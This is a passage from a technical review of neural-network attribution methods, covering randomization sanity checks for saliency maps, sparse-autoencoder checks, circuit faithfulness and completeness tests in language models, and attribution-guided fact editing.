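Sixt and colleagues found that other methods share guided backpropagation's problem. Many methods modify the backward pass to get cleaner maps, often by keeping only positive contributions. One common version of relevance propagation, the $z^+$ rule, ignores negative contributions, so each layer of the backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries.

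Multiplying by many such matrices gradually erases the starting point. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 percent to the other one. We explain target A by starting with all the relevance on the first unit, and target B by starting with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
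| 0 | $1,\ 0$ | $0,\ 1$ |
| 1 | $0.6,\ 0.4$ | $0.4,\ 0.6$ |
| 2 | $0.52,\ 0.48$ | $0.48,\ 0.52$ |
| 3 | $0.504,\ 0.496$ | $0.496,\ 0.504$ |

After three layers, the explanations of two different targets are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

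$$c\,(\gamma^\top v),$$

which is always the same map $c$ times a number. The later layers and the choice of target affect only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes all of it except possibly its sign.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If we change one of the two 0.4s in the example to $-0.4$, the vectors for A and B stay perpendicular however many layers they pass through. The ordinary gradient uses matrices with both positive and negative entries, so it doesn't converge, and neither does gradient times activation.

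Sixt and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors and measured the cosine similarity of the results at the early layers. For nearly every modified method, the results converged to a similarity of at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the simplest relevance rule, which equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other, and it converged too when the researchers removed that interaction. As a more direct check, they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The converging methods produced almost the same map for both classes, with an SSIM near 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

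In convolutional layers the convergence can be partly local, because a small filter mixes only nearby positions. Some methods use the simplest rule in the final dense layers and a positive rule in the convolutional layers below. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights mostly makes whole areas of these methods' maps brighter or darker, while the details within each area stay the same.

Guided backpropagation fails for a somewhat different reason. Its extra ReLUs make the backward pass nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Sixt and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that the method tends to reconstruct the input.

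### Recent relevance methods

The theorem gives no reason to expect this failure in RelP, the relevance-based version of attribution patching, if it uses the simplest rule for linear layers. That rule keeps negative weights, and freezing the gates or halving the gradient at a product doesn't make them positive. The same is true of AttnLRP, a related method that passes relevance back to queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that AttnLRP also uses the half rule for products, and gradient times input at the softmax. The theorem could become relevant again if the linear layers used a rule that favours positive contributions.

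RelP agrees closely with activation patching in GPT-2, which is indirect evidence that it takes later layers into account, since the patching effects depend on those layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) directly tested another recent method, SplitLRP, which separates a network into streams with non-negative weights. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, SplitLRP's maps barely changed. The paper attributes this to the non-negative matrices, which make the values in the backward pass grow so much that changes in the final layers have little effect. Starting the split later, at the 26th layer, made the maps more sensitive. New methods can therefore still have the old problem of insensitivity to later layers, although this result doesn't show how RelP would do on a language model.

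### Replies to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual tasks make the test unfair. A picture from the digit dataset contains nothing but a single digit, so a random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. Their saliency maps would then be similar even if the attribution method were perfect.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object for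 the trained networks and both objects for a random one.

Most of these results are example maps rather than measurements, but they show that guided maps can depend on what a network has learned. They don't contradict Sixt and colleagues, because guided backpropagation may reflect features in early layers and still be insensitive to the last layer, which determines the predicted class. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random or differently trained ones, which can differ in their early layers too.

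Guided backpropagation and several relevance methods do badly in tests on randomized networks. But they did better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and found that the output fell more for these methods than for the other three. Their paper, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, gives two reasons why the randomization test may penalise good maps.

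Randomization tests that measure similarity with SSIM favor noisy attribution maps. One factor in SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, which averages zero if the maps are unrelated. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score on the test. Work on shattered gradients showed that gradients in deep ReLU networks can look like noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may just be noise.

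The second reason is that randomizing a network from the top down leaves a lot unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't either, so a correct map should ignore that patch both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, information also passes around the randomized layer through skip connections. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the logits stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a correct explanation should stay similar too.

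Large activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives ten activations of size 10 and ten of size 1, with random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large activations raise the neuron's input, the probability that the small ones raise it at least as much is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan 10}{\pi}\approx 0.03.$$

This is a case of a theorem by Binder and colleagues, which describes the forward pass rather than any attribution method. Large activations that persist in a map may therefore accurately reflect the random network.

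Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) completely randomized a vision transformer and compared the maps from its built-in explanation method before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests almost no change. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. This can happen when scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, $(1.0,\ 1.1,\ 0.9)$ and $(1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of $-0.5$. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a similar conflict for integrated gradients. The rank correlation fell to about zero after the first randomized layer, with or without the multiplier, but SSIM differed greatly between the two versions.

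Researchers must also choose how to randomize the network. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two different distributions of random weights. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues warn that, depending on how they are drawn, random weights can make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map might then change because of the added noise. Some "fully randomized" networks also keep learned parts. In its test on a vision transformer, *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the trained weights that compute queries, keys and values, along with the normalization layers and position embeddings.

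### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a randomization test shows that a method's output depends on the network's weights, but not that the dependence is correct. The gradient passes even though it gives zero to a saturated unit that determines the output. Random noise also passes, with an excellent score. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues argue that the tests should give only a yes-or-no answer and shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

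A failure is informative if we know that the correct explanation should have changed. Comparing a network's explanations for two classes on the same input is often a cleaner check than randomizing weights, because the activations are identical and only the target differs. If the logits respond to different evidence but the maps are the same, the method can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. The positive relevance rules fail this check. They may still be useful for finding objects, or when only simple local features matter.

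Unless we know how similar the two maps should be, we may fail a method whose scores are accurate. Suppose that, for the four activations in the table, the rest of each network is linear. Each column of scores then exactly equals the effects of ablation in its network, trained or random. The absolute scores are similar because the same units have large effects in both networks. To judge a hidden-layer method, we can also ablate units in the randomized network and compare the scores with the measured effects. This measures accuracy directly, so the expected similarity doesn't matter.

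### Random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of studying networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics without correcting for the number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper's equivalent is to run a whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism and check whether the analysis still finds it.

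Most of its experiments use *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's activations. The usual comparison is with guessing. The paper recommends comparing the trained network with many random networks of the same design. If $b$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, this is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

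Comparing probes with 100 random networks gave very different results from comparing them with chance. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe could predict the locations of places from the word embeddings alone, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing those embeddings through random layers lowered the $R^2$ only to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that they add some spatial information to what the embeddings already contain.

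The paper suggests using the same test for attribution, comparing the correlation between scores and measured effects in trained and random networks. This would be a poor test of accuracy, because activations in a random network also have real effects, and a method that estimates them well should have a high correlation there too. Comparison with random networks is suited to testing whether an analysis has found something the network learned.

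Randomization tests of attribution to learned features check whether the features themselves reflect learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. They had another language model describe each feature from examples, then scored each description by how well it identified the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

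Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in both early and late layers, while features in the trained models' later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since most words appear rarely, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing more. The choice of random weights mattered here too. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's actual initial weights did.

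Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its weights at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values, and trained the rest on activations from trained models such as Gemma-2-2B. These autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones at producing features that match their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and at editing facts through features (0.73 against 0.72). The weights kept close to random could still learn, because their directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so up to 36 percent of a direction's squared length could be new. In a separate test on artificial data with known features and realistic frequencies, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true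 features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance in the activations.

A feature can have a large, correct attribution score even if its direction has no special role in the model. Removing even a random direction from an activation vector usually changes the output, and gradient times activation may estimate that change accurately.

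## How do attribution errors reach claims about mechanisms?

Researchers usually use attribution scores to argue that a model does something in a particular way. An error in a score affects that argument only if it persists through several steps. Typically, researchers rank the components by score, choose a cut-off and treat everything above it as a circuit. They then test the circuit's faithfulness, work out what each part does, and change some parts to see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

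### What each step can catch

Patching every component on the shortlist shows which scores are too high, but it can't find components that are missing from the list.

A faithfulness test may show that something is missing, though an incomplete circuit can also pass. Suppose the target is

$$F = \min(a+b,\ 1) + c$$

with $a = b = c = 1$, so $F = 2$. Gradient times activation gives $c$ a score of 1 and the other two units a score of 0, and removing the units one at a time gives the same numbers.

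| Circuit | Output when we keep only the circuit | Output when we remove only the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 1 | 1 |
| $a,\ c$ | 2 | 1 |
| $a,\ b,\ c$ | 2 | 0 |

The circuit with only $c$ produces half the output, so the test correctly shows that it is incomplete. Adding $a$ brings the output to 2, so we then have no reason to look for $b$.

The last column is a test of *circuit completeness*. If a circuit contains everything that produces a behaviour, removing it should leave none of the behaviour. Here, removing $a$ and $c$ leaves half of it, because $b$ takes over from $a$. Arora and colleagues report both tests, scored so that an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create a similar risk, because a circuit that includes them might pass the faithfulness test even if it omits one of the heads they stand in for.

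A circuit can pass both tests and still be missing components. Suppose effects add up, and the circuit lacks one component that adds 0.5 to the target and another that subtracts 0.5. These two effects cancel, so keeping only the circuit gives the right output, and removing only the circuit leaves no net effect on the target. Neither test checks the roles that researchers assign to the components. Interventions can, but researchers usually intervene on the components they have already found.

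### A head that missed the cut

Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by their effect on 50 prompts from the name task. When they patched the heads, L4H11, in the fifth layer, had the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching gave an estimate of 0.174, less than a quarter of the real effect, which placed the head 27th. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads, so anyone who used attribution patching to pick the top 26 would have missed L4H11.

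The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3, so a researcher who computed it would have had a warning. The table shows what share of the most important heads, as ranked by patching, each method also placed at the top.

| Heads kept | Attribution patching | One-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
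| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

When the list is cut off at 15, 20 or 26 heads, attribution patching misses just one head that belongs there, and that head must be L4H11. Zhang and Wang say that correcting this one head improved recovery at every cut-off. But that correction can't explain the improvement in the top ten, because L4H11 still ranks only 12th after it.

The case is less clear because, in another of their analyses, attribution patching got a perfect score for recovering the top ten heads on this task, ranked by average absolute effect. A perfect score rules out a head that ranks 7th by patching and 27th by attribution. The two analyses presumably used different prompts or averaged the scores differently, so whether attribution patching misses L4H11 might depend on the procedure.

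Patching all 144 heads is easy, so nobody needs to rely on estimates for them. Shortlists from attribution patching are more useful in larger models, where they often missed more of the important heads. On factual prompts, attribution patching's top five included on average only 46 percent of the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 31 percent in Pythia-410M. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, it found 70 percent of the top five heads and 49 percent of the top 20, and the five-step correction raised these figures to 83 and 54 percent. Heads further down the list may have nearly equal effects, in which case small errors can reorder them without much harm.

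More accurate estimates of single effects usually produced better circuits as well, but not always. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, circuits built from five-step estimates beat those from EAP and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's scores in five of six settings. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the name task, where the five-step circuits had a CPR of 2.15, compared with 3.29 for EAP-IG.

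Researchers can misinterpret what a head does even when its attribution scores are right. Zhang and Wang describe L4H11 as a head that detects repeated tokens, and point to its diagonal attention pattern. Wang and colleagues had classified it as a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it and so also produces a diagonal pattern. Zhang and Wang also call L10H7 a name mover, which copies the right name, and L9H9 a negative name mover, which pushes that name's logit down. Wang and colleagues give the two heads the opposite roles. On Zhang and Wang's example prompt, L10H7 gave 74 percent of its attention to the right name and L9H9 gave 85 percent. The sign of each head's direct effect would show which one promotes the name, but these attention patterns don't.

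### Are neuron circuits really less sparse?

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers believed that describing a circuit takes far more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues found that most of the apparent difference came from which activations researchers had counted as neurons, and some of it from how they had scored them.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after the counterfactual "The parent". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 such pairs to compute attribution scores for the difference between the two verbs' logits. They then built circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring units, replaced the activations of all other units with their averages, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

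Earlier comparisons treated each entry of an MLP block's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the block's hidden neurons instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest that hidden neurons make better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A single hidden neuron can also change every entry of the output vector, so a circuit made of output entries may need thousands of units to capture what one neuron does.

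This 100-fold difference came from the choice of component, not from an error in the scores. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. Arora and colleagues found that the choice of component had a similar effect in two Gemma 2 models.

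RelP improved circuits of autoencoder features only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream. In the benchmark results, plain EAP beat it on simple multiple-choice questions. The comparison between RelP and integrated gradients tests whole circuits, so only a ranking based on patching individual neurons would show how much of the gap between the two methods came from wrong scores.

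The circuits are sparse in neurons but not in connections. Getting above 80 percent faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. A diagram with that many connections explains little unless someone can group the neurons into larger parts.

Arora and colleagues tried this with the chat version of the model, on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and tested each group by multiplying its activations by a chosen factor. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group left the top answer the same, so that group's label remains unconfirmed. The test didn't cover the other 234 neurons.

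More recent evidence that neurons are sparse doesn't rely on gradients. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through only a few of the many small MLP blocks in a layer. They removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those blocks on every forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They chose what to remove by activation strength, so attribution errors can't explain the result. Particular abilities could still be damaged more seriously than the average loss suggests.

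### Circuits that change from one study to the next

A circuit can pass its tests and still be hard to reproduce. Li and Subramani studied this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top 10 percent of components by score, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

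They call a circuit *consistent* if it covers most of the components selected for each example, and *specific* if ablating it lowers accuracy on its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. They measured specificity as the difference between those two drops, in percentage points.

| Components and method | Median share of an example's components in the task circuit | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
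| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but shared few neurons from one example to the next. Circuits of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neuron circuits.

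The scores may be correct even though specificity is low. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These components may well be necessary for every task, in which case their high scores are correct. It would still be a mistake to conclude that a component belongs to a mechanism for addition because addition fails without it. The addition circuit did have some components that appeared in none of the other five, and ablating them removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

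The two studies chose neurons differently, which may explain why neuron circuits had low consistency in one while 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement in the other. Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over many similar sentences before choosing any neurons. Li and Subramani chose at least 22,900 neurons for each example separately, and most of those probably had tiny effects. Ablating the few neurons that did recur hurt most tasks far more than ablating a random set of the same size, although ablating the name task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

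The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either one. For heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Circuits of equal size with these overlaps would share about 37 and 72 percent of their components, respectively. EAP-IG's circuits for the Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

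Researchers use both methods to estimate the effects of patching, so where the two rankings disagree, at least one is wrong about those effects. Someone comparing two papers could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms. EAP-IG's own results also vary when the prompts or the method's settings change, according to a 2026 variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet that Zhang and Wang cite.

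Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove one source of instability, the choice of counterfactual input. They write five paraphrases of each prompt and compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights. If a weight matrix receives the input $h$, and the gradient at its output is $g$, then the gradient for the matrix is

$$g\,h^\top.$$

It is large when the input is strongly active and the output has a strong effect on the loss, so it contains much of the same information as gradient times activation.

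The method averages this gradient over the paraphrases of each of 100 examples. Within each layer, it treats the attention heads as one block and the MLP weights as another, and finds the few directions that account for 95 percent of the squared size of each block's gradients. A head gets a high score if its weights make up a large part of those directions and the gradients in its block point the same way across examples.

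Wording clearly affected the gradients. On the name task, gradients for paraphrases of the same example were 57 percent as far apart as the average gradients for different examples. Across all 12 tasks, this figure ranged from 13 to 81 percent.

In GPT-2 small, the method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG did. Its ten highest-ranked heads for the name task were all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as were EAP-IG's top ten. It also identified seven heads as specific to the name task, six of which were in that circuit. These results do not necessarily conflict with Li and Subramani's, since many of the components their circuits shared were MLP blocks.

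The method computes the scores without counterfactual inputs, but Zhang and colleagues still used them to test the rankings. Saturation also remains a problem, because if $g$ is zero, the gradient for the whole matrix is zero. The main experiments measure how well the top heads account for the behaviour, not how much the ranking changes with a new set of paraphrases. Both models had fewer than 170 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the directions they find as "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators".

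### Attribution scores during training

In all these cases, the components exist before anyone scores them, so researchers can check a doubtful score by patching the component. Errors are harder to undo when the scores help to create the components. This was a risk in early work on *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into a sum of parts so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

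In early 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into parts. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on an input, keeps the highest-scoring parts, and trains the parts so that the ones it keeps reproduce the original network's output on their own. If saturation gave an essential part a score of zero, training would leave it out and adjust the other parts to compensate. Patching the finished parts might not reveal the error, because the wrong scores helped shape them.

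Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced the gradient scores with learned ones in stochastic parameter decomposition. Small added networks predict each part's importance $g$, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies the part by a random number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A part can therefore have an importance of 0 only if the output stays the same however much of the part is removed. This tests the part over a range of values instead of relying on the slope at one point.

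They said they switched to the new method mainly because the old one needed a lot of computing and was sensitive to settings. The change is therefore weak evidence that attribution errors had made the earlier results unreliable.

Defenders of gradient attributions say that they nearly always match ablation, especially with integrated gradients, and that the real difficulty is interpreting them. They often do match for small components such as autoencoder features, and averaging over prompts can help a great deal. When Zhang and Wang first averaged over factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching found the five most important heads. On a typical single prompt, it found only 47 percent of them. A claim about how a model handled one prompt therefore needs more checking than a claim about a task in general.

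### Using scores to choose where to edit

Researchers can also use attribution scores to choose which parts of a model to change. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) aim to update a fact so that the model also uses it in reasoning. After an ordinary edit, a model may correctly name a country's new prime minister but still give the old one's party when asked which party the prime minister leads.

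To find the relevant circuit, Zhao and colleagues combine two facts into one question, such as who is head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen. The counterfactual input asks the same about Lionel Messi. They score the connections with EAP-IG, using five steps, and keep the top 4,000 in GPT-2 Large. They then train small additions to the weights of the modules in that circuit and freeze everything else. On the full benchmark, this gave 50.4 percent accuracy on questions that require reasoning, compared with 35.0 percent for the best earlier method. On a subset of 1,000 cases, they varied which modules training could change:

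| Modules that training can change | Direct questions | Questions that require reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the EAP-IG circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP blocks only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Those on randomly chosen connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

If a module's score is too low, it is left out of the circuit and training can't change it. An experiment with smaller circuits suggests that this might hurt multi-step reasoning more than direct recall. With only 100 to 300 connections, the edited model still answered about 62 percent of direct questions correctly, but its accuracy on four-step questions fell to about 25 percent. Someone who tested only direct recall would not notice that the circuit was incomplete. Accuracy levelled off at about 2,000 connections, so a generous cut-off gives some protection against scores that are too low. Zhao and colleagues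 acknowledge that too few integration steps could produce incomplete circuits.

If a module's score is too high, training can change the module even though it has little to do with the fact. The change may be tiny, but it could still affect other facts that depend on that module. Such side effects are plausible because the circuits for different facts overlapped much more than random sets would. The measured side effects were small. After editing, accuracy changed by 0.10 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 0.24 points on a test of common sense. However, GPT-2 models score close to chance on MMLU, so if these figures come from them, MMLU accuracy had little room to fall.

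A successful edit doesn't prove that the circuit was right. If the circuit lacks a module, training may change the other modules to compensate, much as a backup head can hide a missing part in a faithfulness test. Li and Subramani also cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues as evidence that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit it.

The comparison with random connections is hard to interpret because it isn't clear why the random version did much worse than training the whole model. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 connections, counted the way EAP counts them for GPT-2 small. Essentially every head and MLP block would have at least one of a random 4,000 connections starting or ending at it, so training should have been able to change at least part of nearly every component.

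The ablation study also doesn't include circuits chosen by actual patching, so it doesn't show how much attribution errors worsen the results. A comparison with RelP would also help, because RelP tends to select quite different components from EAP-IG. If edits based on each circuit worked equally well, their success would not be good evidence for either circuit.
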